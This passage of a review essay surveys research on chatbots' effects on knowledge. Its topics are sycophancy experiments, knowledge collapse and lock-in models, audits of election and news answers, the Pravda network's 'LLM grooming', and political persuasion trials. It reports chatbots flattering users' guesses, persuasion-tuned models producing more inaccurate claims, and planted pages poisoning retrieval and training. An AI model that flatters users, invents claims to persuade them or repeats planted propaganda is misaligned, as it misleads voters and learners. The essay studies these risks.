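Every example in the groups with specific instructions obeyed the true rule, so participants could be misled without being told anything false. Suppose a participant guesses "even numbers rising by two" and the chatbot replies with 8-10-12. Among even numbers up to 100, only 48 sequences fit that guess, but 125,000 fit the true rule, which allows any three even numbers in any order. A random example would be about 2,600 times as likely to be 8-10-12 under the guessed rule as under the true one, so a participant who believes the example is random is right to become much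 more confident in the guess.

The user's mistake is to believe that the chatbot chose the example at random. A random example, such as 84-6-30, would have refuted the guess at once. Batista and Griffiths prove that examples drawn from users' own guesses leave the mix of beliefs across many users unchanged on average, although each user becomes surer of their own guess, even without bias or vanity.

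Their experiment supports the idea but was brief and had low stakes. About 16% of the random group gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% of the group whose examples fitted their guesses, so some of the most frustrated people may be missing from the figures. A fifth group used a chatbot instructed to be enthusiastic and found the rule 11.8% of the time, no worse than the group with the standard chatbot, so the harm seems to have come from the choice of helpful-looking examples rather than from praise.

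This also suggests why sycophancy can harm learners. When novices worked on problem-solving tasks in *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a less sycophantic chatbot changed more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

### What happens over several weeks

Most of these trials measured people's views within minutes, so they can't show whether a change lasts. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Every other day, some participants discussed matters such as relationships and habits with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, while others used no chatbot.

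People who used the sycophantic chatbot were no more certain of their views than those who used the neutral one, and their certainty didn't grow over the sessions. They didn't become less intellectually humble either. This is evidence that sycophantic chatbots don't steadily make people overconfident, at least when giving personal advice. No comparable trial has tracked political opinions for weeks.

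The sycophantic chatbot did weaken people's preference for asking friends and family over the AI, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale compared with the neutral group. Its users were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 compared with 5.70), although they spent no less time with other people. A person could therefore enter a bubble gradually, without becoming more extreme, by turning less often to people who might disagree.

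It is less clear whether users will seek out such chatbots. In a separate test by Ibrahim and colleagues, 55% of 500 people preferred the sycophantic chatbot to the neutral and challenging ones. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people slightly preferred a standard chatbot to a more flattering version. The standard chatbot already flattered people, though, so both results would make sense if users like validation only up to a point.

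### True statements that go out of date

A narrow selection that everyone shares is harder to notice than a personal one, because nobody nearby has heard anything different. AI may produce such a shared selection partly because models learn from text written in the past. In a 2024 paper that Coeckelbergh discusses, John Wihbey calls knowledge stuck in the past "epistemic anachronism". He worries that AI will keep reinforcing old ideas and preferences while people miss what those around them have begun to think.

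Suppose most residents of a town wrote in favour of a bypass five years ago but have since turned against it, mainly in conversation with one another. A chatbot could accurately report what they wrote and still mislead a newcomer about what they want now.

Coeckelbergh's term "epistemic incest" refers to a closed loop in which models deal only with old data and machine-written text. A cutoff date in the training text is enough for anachronism, but the loop closes only if machine-written text also crowds out new human writing.

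Live web search largely solves the problem of outdated training text, since a chatbot can look up this morning's council minutes. Search does less about the feedback loop, because the pages it finds may themselves be machine-written. It also can't find what nobody has written down. Wihbey is especially concerned about this tacit knowledge, which includes people's intuitions and experiences. A chatbot can't detect that the residents have changed their minds until somebody publishes a poll or an article about it.

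Even up-to-date and accurate answers could slow the growth of knowledge. Joe Slater, one of the three philosophers who wrote *ChatGPT is bullshit*, makes this argument in *LLMs can be harmful, even when not making stuff up*. Some views held by most experts are false, and chatbots may entrench these views by repeating them, making challenges to orthodoxy rarer. Web search wouldn't obviously help, since a search for the expert view will usually find it.

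### Peterson's model of knowledge collapse

Model collapse affects what models learn. Peterson (2024), in *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, asks whether something similar could happen to what people know, even if the models themselves don't get worse. His model works roughly as follows:

1. Knowledge forms a bell-shaped distribution, with common ideas in the middle and unusual ones in the tails.
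2. Each person can learn by traditional methods, which reach the whole distribution, or use AI, which is cheaper but stays near the middle.
3. People choose whatever benefits them most, and what they learn also becomes available to everyone else.
4. The public's picture of the world comes from the 100 most recent contributions. The further it lies from the true distribution, the worse off society is.

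For example, suppose a fifth of all worthwhile ideas lie in the tails and AI never reaches them. If everyone uses traditional methods, about 20 of the latest 100 contributions will come from the tails, but if 90% of people switch to AI, only about two will.

People may switch even when it makes the community worse off. A 20% discount cuts ten hours of research to eight, so someone who values the unusual material at one hour of effort will take the discount, even if other people would have gained 20 hours' worth of benefit from that material. In the default version of Peterson's model, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount than with no discount.

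That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. Peterson's public remembers only the last 100 contributions, much as each generation of synthetic data replaced the one before in some experiments. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that keeping the old data made a great difference, and libraries and archives keep old knowledge too. If Peterson's public could draw on every past contribution, unusual ideas would become a smaller share of the total but wouldn't disappear. His assumption describes what people currently discuss more realistically than what they could look up.

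The contrast between AI and traditional research is also too sharp. Someone can ask a chatbot for minority views or forgotten theories, and easy access to answers may lead people to explore subjects they would otherwise ignore. Peterson points out that people, unlike models, can deliberately seek out diverse sources if they think it worth the effort. But someone who has never encountered an unusual idea may not know that it is worth looking for.

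Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, describe another route to a similar outcome. When people solve a problem themselves, they often add a little to common knowledge, for example by posting the solution on a forum. An AI agent that solves the problem privately removes the reason to make that effort. Each person gets good advice, but the shared stock of knowledge grows more slowly. Under some conditions, more accurate AI could leave people worse off.

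*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions, as partial evidence for this theory. But it objects that the outcome depends on how readily people stop making an effort, which nobody has measured, and that the theory's model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. The second objection seems particularly strong, because a discovery made with AI can become shared knowledge like any other.

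### Counting the claims

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured how varied language models' claims are. They asked 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded requests for each topic. Software split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. For comparison, they did the same with up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search.

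Their score is the effective number of different claims:

diversity = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of claims with a particular meaning. Four claims that appear equally often give a score of 4. If one of them makes up 97% of the total and the others 1% each, the score is only about 1.2, because readers will nearly always meet the same claim.

Newer models generally gave more varied claims than older ones, except in the Qwen family. This counts against the idea that models' output keeps narrowing. However, every model scored lower for variety than web search. The best, GPT-5, averaged 2,621, compared with 3,110 for search, and Wright and colleagues think the true gap is larger because their method understates the variety of the web pages.

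Models answering from memory scored about 940 on average, and retrieving passages from web pages for them added about 657. The historical events among the topics all took place before the models' training data ended, so more recent news doesn't explain the gain. Search results come from many writers and contain a wider range of claims than a model tends to produce unaided. The benefit could shrink if machine-written pages come to dominate the results.

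The gain was also larger for topics associated with the United States than for those associated with many other countries, probably because Wright and colleagues searched from the US. They also compared the models' English answers with Wikipedia. For five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English edition more than the local-language one, and for none did they clearly reflect the local-language edition more. A person who asks in English about an Ethiopian or Brazilian leader may therefore get a version written by foreigners.

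A high score isn't always good, because a false claim adds as much variety as a true one. Smaller models scored higher than larger ones, which Wright and colleagues attribute to larger models memorising more. Smaller models may also score higher because they make more varied mistakes. The score measures variety across 200 answers, while a user may read only one. If millions of people ask in similar words, they will see much less variety than the model can produce.

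### The lock-in hypothesis

A feedback loop between models and their users could also reduce the variety of beliefs. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu and colleagues (2025) propose that models learn people's beliefs from text, repeat them to users, and later train on what those users write. Existing beliefs, including false ones, could then become very hard to change.

The loop alone doesn't narrow the range of views. Suppose 60% of people hold one view and 40% another, and in each round a fifth of people adopt whichever view a chatbot gives them. If the chatbot gives each view as often as people hold it, the split will stay near 60 to 40. If it instead favours the more common view by squaring the odds, so that 3 to 2 becomes 9 to 4, the majority view will grow to 62% after one round and 86% after ten. The danger therefore depends on whether models over-represent views that are already common,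 and on how many people adopt the views they give.

Qiu and colleagues tested the hypothesis in simulations where language models played the people, and in records of real conversations with GPT models. The simulations can show at most that lock-in is possible, since language models may influence one another more easily than they influence people. In the real conversations, diversity dropped suddenly after the release of new GPT versions and stayed lower.

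The usage data fit the hypothesis but don't establish it. A new version may attract different users or encourage existing ones to ask for different things, and what people type into a chatbot doesn't reliably show what they believe. A feedback loop that depends on retraining should also work gradually, over several generations of models. Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models make more varied claims doesn't settle the question, because users' beliefs could still become more alike.

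### Opposite sides, same arguments

Personal bubbles can occur alongside sameness across users. A user's opinion may determine which side a chatbot takes, while its training determines which arguments it gives for that side. Two neighbours who disagree about a bypass could get opposite answers, yet each would get the same few arguments as thousands of others on their side and might not hear any others. On questions where users reveal no opinion, such as the causes of a war, the chatbot has less to adapt to, so sameness is the greater risk.

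Conlon and Schwardmann's result is therefore reassuring about personal bubbles, but what it implies about sameness is harder to judge. On tasks with a correct answer, people moved closer together and became more accurate. There is no correct amount of money to give a stranger, so agreement on the amount isn't obviously an improvement. But Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between two groups' average choices, which could shrink without choices within each group becoming less varied.

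Web search is better at making models' answers more varied overall than at getting people out of their own bubbles. It made models' claims more varied in Wright and colleagues' tests. But the chatbots in *Generative Echo Chamber?* also used retrieval, and people still asked the neutral chatbot leading questions even though its documents were balanced. Someone who asks only for the benefits of a bypass may get a wider range of benefits without hearing about the drawbacks.

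Asking a second chatbot may help if it really differs from the first. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues that a range of models can preserve more knowledge than a single one, since each loses different information. But two models trained on much the same text may not be independent sources. Nguyen accepts that agreement can carry weight even when it isn't independent, as when scientists in other fields have good reasons for trusting climate specialists. By the same reasoning, two chatbots that both rely on a sound source deserve some trust, but their agreement adds little if both learned the claim from the same unreliable page.

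## Chatbots as sources on news and elections

A voter who asks a chatbot whether she can still register needs an answer that is correct, complete and up to date. In an international survey by the Reuters Institute, 10% of people used chatbots for news in 2026, up three percentage points from 2025, as did 16% of those under 35, according to Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026). Audits of chatbots' answers have found many errors, but in trials that measured what people knew after using a chatbot, people learned about as much from chatbots as from search engines.

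### Voting questions in ten US states

In June 2026, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation that studies disinformation and extremism, tested six chatbots on US elections (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*). For each of ten states, ISD wrote 15 ordinary questions, such as whether people there can vote by mail, and five leading questions built on false or misleading claims. It put each question to each chatbot once in English and once in Spanish, with web search switched on, and collected 2,400 answers.

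For every ordinary question, the researchers compiled a full answer from official sources, including deadlines, exceptions and likely changes in the law. A language model compared the chatbots' answers with these references, and then seven analysts graded them by hand:

- Accurate answers were current, specific and complete.
- Incomplete answers were right on the main point, but a voter who relied on one could still miss a deadline or have a ballot rejected.
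- Outdated answers gave dates from an earlier election or described a law that had since changed.
- Inaccurate answers contradicted the reference or invented a rule, deadline or document.

In English, 71% of the answers were accurate, 16% incomplete, 6% outdated and 6% inaccurate. De la Fuente and colleagues conclude that 12% could mislead people enough to affect their ability to vote. They leave incomplete answers out of that figure, although by their own definition these could also prevent someone from voting. Some of the omissions were minor, so probably between 12% and 29% of the answers were risky.

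Many errors concerned rules that had changed. When Arizona officials can't verify the signature on a ballot, the voter used to have five business days after the election to fix the problem. For the election on 3 November 2026, the limit was five calendar days, so the deadline was 8 November instead of 10 November. Five of the six chatbots gave the old rule at least once. In Pennsylvania, each of the six said in at least one language that officials could reject a mail ballot just because the voter had misdated the envelope or left the date off, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025.

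The chatbots also handled a rule better when asked about it directly, but voters who have never heard of a rule can't ask about it. Utah asks people who vote by mail for four digits of identification, but officials can check the signature instead if the digits are missing. When the question was about the digits, 10 of 12 answers mentioned this fallback. Of the 36 answers to three broader questions about voting by mail, only 9 mentioned the digits and only 4 explained the fallback.

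| Model | Accurate in English (%) | Accurate in Spanish (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 89 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google) | 84 | About 63 |
| Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 66 | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (Anthropic) | 64 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63 | 40 |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 61 | 38 |

Each figure comes from 150 answers, so chance could shift it by up to about 8 points. GPT-5.5 and Gemini were clearly better than the other four in English, but the order of those four could be due to chance.

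De la Fuente and colleagues picked states with recent legal changes or controversies, where outdated answers are most likely, so the models may do better on average nationwide. They also reached five of the six models through the developers' programming interfaces, which may lack safeguards that the consumer apps have. They ran the test before the autumn, when OpenAI planned to start showing voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works in ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*.

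Errors were still common in October. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises an NPR report on a study of seven chatbots by the consultancy Dewey Square Group. The study found that 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude was wrong or out of date about one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten. OpenAI and Anthropic disputed parts of the findings.

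### Worse answers in Spanish

In ISD's audit, 71% of the English answers were accurate, compared with 55% of the Spanish ones. Answers that left out something the voter needed accounted for roughly 10 points of that 16-point gap. Outdated and inaccurate answers, which made up 12% of the total in English and 18% in Spanish, accounted for the rest. When asked whether people can vote by mail in a given state, the chatbots answered accurately 77% of the time in English but only 42% of the time in Spanish.

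The Spanish answers were at least as long as the English ones, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Some chatbots translated election terms too literally and confused polling places with county election offices. Differences in grading could also have produced a gap, so the analysts rechecked 300 answers where the two languages differed most, comparing them side by side.

Part of the cause may be that the chatbots didn't always search. Answers that cited no sources, probably because the chatbot hadn't searched, were complete only about a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. On the leading questions, one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English ones.

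De la Fuente and colleagues doubt that the gap will close on its own as models improve. Their results on this are mixed. GPT-5.5, the most accurate model in English, lost only 7 points in Spanish, but Gemini, the second most accurate, lost over 20.

### Leading questions about fraud

The chatbots did much better when a question contained a false claim. They refuted the claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and endorsed it in 1% and 2%, respectively.

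The chatbots did well partly because journalists had already debunked many of the claims, and the chatbots could find those articles. They were weaker on vaguer worries. On a question about "ballot harvesting" (collecting other people's ballots) in North Carolina, only Grok refuted the claim. The researchers asked each question once and didn't challenge the answers, so they describe the results as an encouraging best case.

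### Full Fact and the broadcasters

The quality of a chatbot's answers can vary from day to day, so Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* grades the answers for factual accuracy, openness about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which includes balance.

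Many of the answers were reliable, and none repeated the central falsehood behind the more sensitive questions. But some chatbots presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied in all four nations. In a few cases the answers were clearly inconsistent, and one model's answer became incoherent.

For the best-known audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assess about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Pew Research Center's *New research shows AI assistants often misrepresent news content* reports that 81% of the answers had some kind of problem and 45% had at least one significant one. Sourcing problems were common, and 20% of answers had major accuracy problems,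 such as invented details or outdated information.

Gemini raised the average considerably. The EBU reported that 76% of its answers had significant problems, largely because of poor sourcing. If all four assistants answered the same number of questions, the other three had significant problems in about 35% of their answers on average.

The 2025 study was the second round, after a smaller BBC study that February. The EBU describes some improvement since then but warns against comparing the two sets of results directly. DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* says the broadcasters wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, however, the EBU's campaign for AI rules that protect public broadcasters was still using the October 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants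 had changed a great deal since those figures were collected. The broadcasters also compete with chatbots for audiences, which is a reason to want independent graders as well.

### Why the error rates don't compare

forumai's *Introducing NewsBench* found at least one factual error in about 30% of chatbot answers, ranging from 9% for ChatGPT to 43% for Grok. NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates news sources, found that ten chatbots repeated false claims about controversial news 35% of the time, up from 18% a year earlier. These audits measure different things, so their results should not be ranked against each other.

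| Audit | Questions | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| De la Fuente and colleagues, English only | Voting rules, many recently changed | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 12% |
| The same | The same | As above, or incomplete | 29% |
| Dewey Square Group, as reported by Bot Mutiny | Voting logistics | Outdated or inaccurate answer | 13.9% |
| forumai | News and politics | At least one factual error | About 30% |
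| NewsGuard | False claims in the news | Repeating the claim | 35% |
| EBU | News and current affairs | At least one significant problem, including sourcing | 45% |

The choice of questions alone can change a chatbot's measured error rate several-fold. Suppose a chatbot gets 5% of questions about settled rules wrong and 50% of questions about rules that have just changed. Its error rate in an audit will be 9.5% if 10% of the questions concern changed rules, and 32% if 60% do.

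Longer answers also fare worse when one mistake makes the whole answer count as a failure. If a chatbot gets 98% of claims right, an answer with five independent claims has about a 10% chance of containing an error, while one with 20 has about a 33% chance. A chatbot that gives short answers may therefore look more accurate while telling people less.

Refusals also keep error rates down. In a test during the 2024 UK election, Google's Gemini often declined to answer, while ChatGPT-4o usually answered and was right 78% of the time, according to the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks*. Web access also affects error rates, and some tests, such as AA-Omniscience, are run without it.

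Comparing Gemini's results across the two studies could be misleading. Gemini did worst in the broadcasters' study and second best in English in ISD's. Google had released newer models in between, but the broadcasters also penalised poor sourcing, while ISD graded whether the voting advice was right. These two results therefore can't establish how much Gemini improved. Repeating the same questions with the same grading would measure change much better.

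The questions in an audit also do not represent what people usually ask. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of real conversations, found that political use of chatbots was mostly practical and went well beyond elections. Seeking information, writing and working with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages. A person asking for help with a letter to a tax office may get quite different errors from someone asking about a registration deadline.

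### What people learn from chatbots

An audit can't show whether people believe a wrong answer or would have found a better one elsewhere. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) studied this by comparing chatbot users with search engine users. Most of the team worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

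Researchers first surveyed 2,499 people just after the 2024 UK general election. Of those who used chatbots, 32% had asked one about politics or current affairs in the previous four weeks. The researchers estimated that this group made up as much as 13% of eligible voters. When people picked their sources for following politics from a list, only 9% chose chatbots.

In the main trial, 1,147 people rated 16 statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy on a seven-point scale. Half of the statements were true. Each person then researched two of the four topics, using either a search engine or one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral), and rated all the statements again. The topics they hadn't researched served as a comparison.

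People came to believe the true statements more and the false ones less, by nearly the same amount whether they used chatbots or search. In the researchers' statistical model, research had an effect of 0.26, and the difference between chatbots and search was 0.02, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.13. Chatbot users finished slightly sooner, taking 18 minutes on average compared with 20 for search users.

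Luettgau and colleagues treat this as evidence that the two methods are equivalent, because the interval covers the whole range of differences they consider negligible, from −0.05 to 0.05. Showing equivalence usually requires the interval to fit inside that range instead. With this interval, search could be better by about a third of the average effect, or chatbots by about half of it. The trial found no sign that chatbots inform people less well than search, but it was too small to show that they do equally well.

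Unlike audits, the trial recorded what people believed afterwards and compared chatbots with search engines. Errors that readers noticed or ignored therefore did not count against the chatbots. The comparison matters because people who use search engines also open outdated pages and misread official ones. ISD's audit had no human searchers for comparison, so its 12% error rate doesn't show whether chatbots mislead people more than search engines do.

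However, an average gain in knowledge can hide a rare but serious mistake, such as a wrong deadline that keeps a few people from voting. The trial's statements also concerned long-running policy debates, not rules that had changed a few months before. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one country, short sessions and few models, and did not test the newer chatbots that search the web. Those chatbots should be more up to date, though ISD's results show that searching doesn't always prevent outdated answers.

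Other experiments have had similar results. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey assigned Americans to ChatGPT, Google or no help, then tested them on crime rates and vaccine safety. The ChatGPT group learned more than the group with no help and about as much as the Google group.

A chatbot that relies on a good source can inform voters better than plain text. Ash, Galletta and Opocher built BallotBot from California's official guide to the November 2024 ballot measures and randomly gave voters either the chatbot or a standard digital guide. The chatbot helped people answer in-depth questions and made them less overconfident, whereas sycophantic chatbots in other trials had the opposite effect on confidence.

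The benefit may not reach everyone equally. Jaidka and Furniturewala report in *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News* that searching with a chatbot can widen the gap in political knowledge between men and women.

### How planted pages could reach an answer

These errors were presumably all accidental, but someone could also plant false pages for chatbots to find. The main suspect is Pravda, a pro-Russian network of about 150 websites that does no original reporting and republishes material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. It published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, or nearly 10,000 a day, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. Yet The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, concluded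 that the network appeared to be aimed more at chatbots than at people, a tactic it called "LLM grooming", according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

A false story could get into an answer through retrieval if a user asks about an alleged incident and the search tool returns a Pravda page, which the model then summarises. This can happen within hours of publication, and one page may be enough if nothing better matches the question. The user may at least see a link to the page, and a search company can stop the problem by removing the site from its results.

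A chatbot could also learn the story during training, if the developer's corpus includes the pages. Copying the story to many sites makes this more likely, since models learn repeated claims more readily. This would take months, and its effect is uncertain because developers filter their data. But a model that had learned the claim could repeat it without any link, and removing the original pages would not change the model.

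In early 2025, NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread, and reported that the chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Lawfare treats deliberate grooming as a real tactic and adds that chatbots can also pick up false stories by accident once propagandists have spread them through enough fringe websites.

### The dispute over grooming

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, published in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found much less cause for alarm. They criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its grading scheme, for using obscure questions designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers as repeating a claim even though the chatbot had flagged it as disinformation.

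They also ran their own test in April 2025, with 13 questions about pro-Kremlin claims. They put each question to ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 four times from Manchester and four times from Bern, which gave 416 answers. Of these, 21 (5%) supported the false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site.

All 34 citations came in answers to narrow questions about details that mainstream outlets hadn't covered, and none came in the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. Alyukov and colleagues therefore blame data voids, meaning subjects with few reliable sources. If the only page about a supposed laboratory in Armenia is a Pravda page, a search tool will find it whether or not anyone planted it for chatbots.

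The contrast is less firm than one might expect from 416 answers, because the 96 answers came from repeating only three questions. Of the 34 answers that linked to the Pravda network, four used the link to support the false claim. About a third of the others presented the network's claims as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a propaganda site more credit than it deserves.

At least 17 of the 21 answers that supported a false claim did so without using a Pravda link. Gemini gave 14 of the 21, while nearly all the Pravda citations came from Copilot. So retrieving Pravda pages can't explain most of the false answers in this test. The chatbots may have found the claims on other sites, learned them in training, invented support for them or accepted the question's premise. Alyukov and colleagues consider invention unlikely, because several chatbots made the same false statements and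 none gave fabricated links, but they didn't test for it.

ISD's 2026 audit also counted citations, which can't settle the question about training. De la Fuente and colleagues saw no evidence of manipulated training data in the sources that chatbots cited, of which about 60% were government pages and 25% came from civic nonprofits. That is good news about retrieval, but a chatbot can repeat a claim it learned in training without citing a source. A better test would be to compare models trained before and after the network spread a particular story, with web search turned off.

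Data voids and deliberate planting may also work together. Alyukov and colleagues argue that if Pravda were exploiting voids, it would concentrate on niche subjects, whereas it translates pro-Kremlin material in bulk. But a network that publishes 10,000 articles a day can fill voids without targeting them. Most of the articles will lose out to better sources, but a few will happen to be the only page on their subject.

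If voids are the weak point, reliable publishers can help by filling them. Alyukov and colleagues suggest that search engines flag to users, and to chatbots that rely on their results, when a search returns few good sources, and work with news organisations to cover neglected subjects. But publishing a correct article doesn't always stop chatbots from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake images and false claims circulating online, and got misinformation from them both before and after publishing its own fact-checks.

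## Political persuasion by chatbots

The chatbots in the news and election audits had no instructions to take sides, but a campaign could easily tell a chatbot to do so. Several large trials have measured how far people's opinions move when a chatbot argues for one side.

### Nineteen models and 707 issues

In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Science, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 707 British political issues. Their manuscript reports 76,977 participants, all UK adults. Each person rated a political statement from 0 (disagree) to 100 (agree), talked to a model instructed to argue for a particular position, and then rated the statement again. Conversations averaged seven exchanges and nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

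The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8. Conversation moved people more than reading did, since a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved them by only 6.1 points. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

The table compares several ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Share of claims rated accurate |
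|---|---|---|
| Ten times more computing power in pretraining | +1.6 | Higher, where later training was the same |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | 12.5 points lower |
| Sending the most persuasive of at least 12 draft replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | 2.2 points lower |
| Training on earlier persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, possibly by chance | 4.9 points higher |
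| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | +2.3 | 10 to 16 points lower in the most persuasive models |

Giving the model information about the user added only about 0.4 points, much less than one might expect from the publicity about political "microtargeting" (fitting messages to individual voters).

Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which of a chatbot's draft replies would change the user's mind most, then used it to choose the reply. This method made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model of that size can run on a laptop, so safeguards in the big companies' products wouldn't stop a determined propagandist.

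### Why persuasive models say more that is false

Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model with web search to check 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims as accurate, but accuracy generally fell when developers' later training, the reward model or the instructions made a model more persuasive. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62% of its claims when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions.

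Asking for facts probably produced more falsehoods because it increased the number of claims. GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 otherwise. David Rand, a senior researcher on the project, told Scientific American (*AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*) that a chatbot which runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws". Across the eight sets of instructions, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.3 points of persuasion.

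Suppose a model knows ten good facts in favour of a bypass. It can stay truthful in a conversation that calls for eight claims, but if its instructions push it to make 25, it must draw the other 15 from weaker evidence or invent them. The reward model did not account for this, because it scored replies only on how much they would persuade the user, much as the shoppers' ratings in the earlier experiment rewarded pleasing claims.

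Larger models with the same later training, however, were both more persuasive and more accurate, presumably because they had more facts to draw on. Greater persuasiveness comes with lower accuracy when someone tries to get more claims out of a model than it can support.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated that a chatbot combining the most persuasive model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they initially disagreed. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, across all the conditions tested. Each conversation would therefore contain almost seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, and roughly 16 accurate claims instead of five.

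False claims may not themselves make chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a large Llama model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points. Across all conditions, models that made more false claims were also no more persuasive than others that made the same total number of claims.

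Later experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) support the idea that volume matters. They compared newer models with human persuaders who could earn cash bonuses. The models beat elite competitive debaters by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. They wrote nearly 300 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI.

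The people being persuaded could hardly tell when a persuader was inaccurate. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. A campaign would therefore lose little by using a chatbot that invents things, unless a journalist or a rival checked its claims.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, cast some doubt on whether facts make chatbots more persuasive. They gave newer models the same instruction to use information. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 somewhat more persuasive but nearly halved the effect of GPT-5, from 20 percentage points to 11, so the best instructions probably vary from model to model. Conversations with more sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others, but those in which the chatbot urged people to act, for example by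 signing a petition, were much more persuasive. This second finding may partly reflect people who were already changing their minds, since a chatbot may suggest a petition only once the user is starting to agree.

### Changing people's choice of candidate

In a Nature paper published on the same day as the Science paper, Lin and colleagues tried to change which candidate people favoured. Participants in three countries talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two main candidates. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the chatbots had instructions to be respectful and factual, and participants knew the AI would try to persuade them.

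| Election | Participants | When they talked to the chatbot | Shift among people who opposed the candidate (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2024 | 2,306 | About two months before | 3.9 towards Harris, 1.5 or 2.3 towards Trump |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | In the last week | About 10 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | In the last two weeks | About 10 |

Accounts differ on the size of the shift towards Donald Trump. Waldron (2026) gives 1.5 points in Cornell University's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, while one of the researchers gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. Vargiu and Nai (2025) report in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the American effect remained a month later.

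The largest shift came in a smaller experiment with about 500 people on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelic drugs. This may be because most Americans had already heard a great deal about Trump and Kamala Harris, but probably few had heard many arguments about psychedelics, so more of what the chatbot said was new to them. The least politically informed participants were also the easiest to persuade.

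When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbots from using facts, their persuasive effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. Chen and colleagues object that such a ban may make a model worse at conversation in general, which would make facts seem more important than they are.

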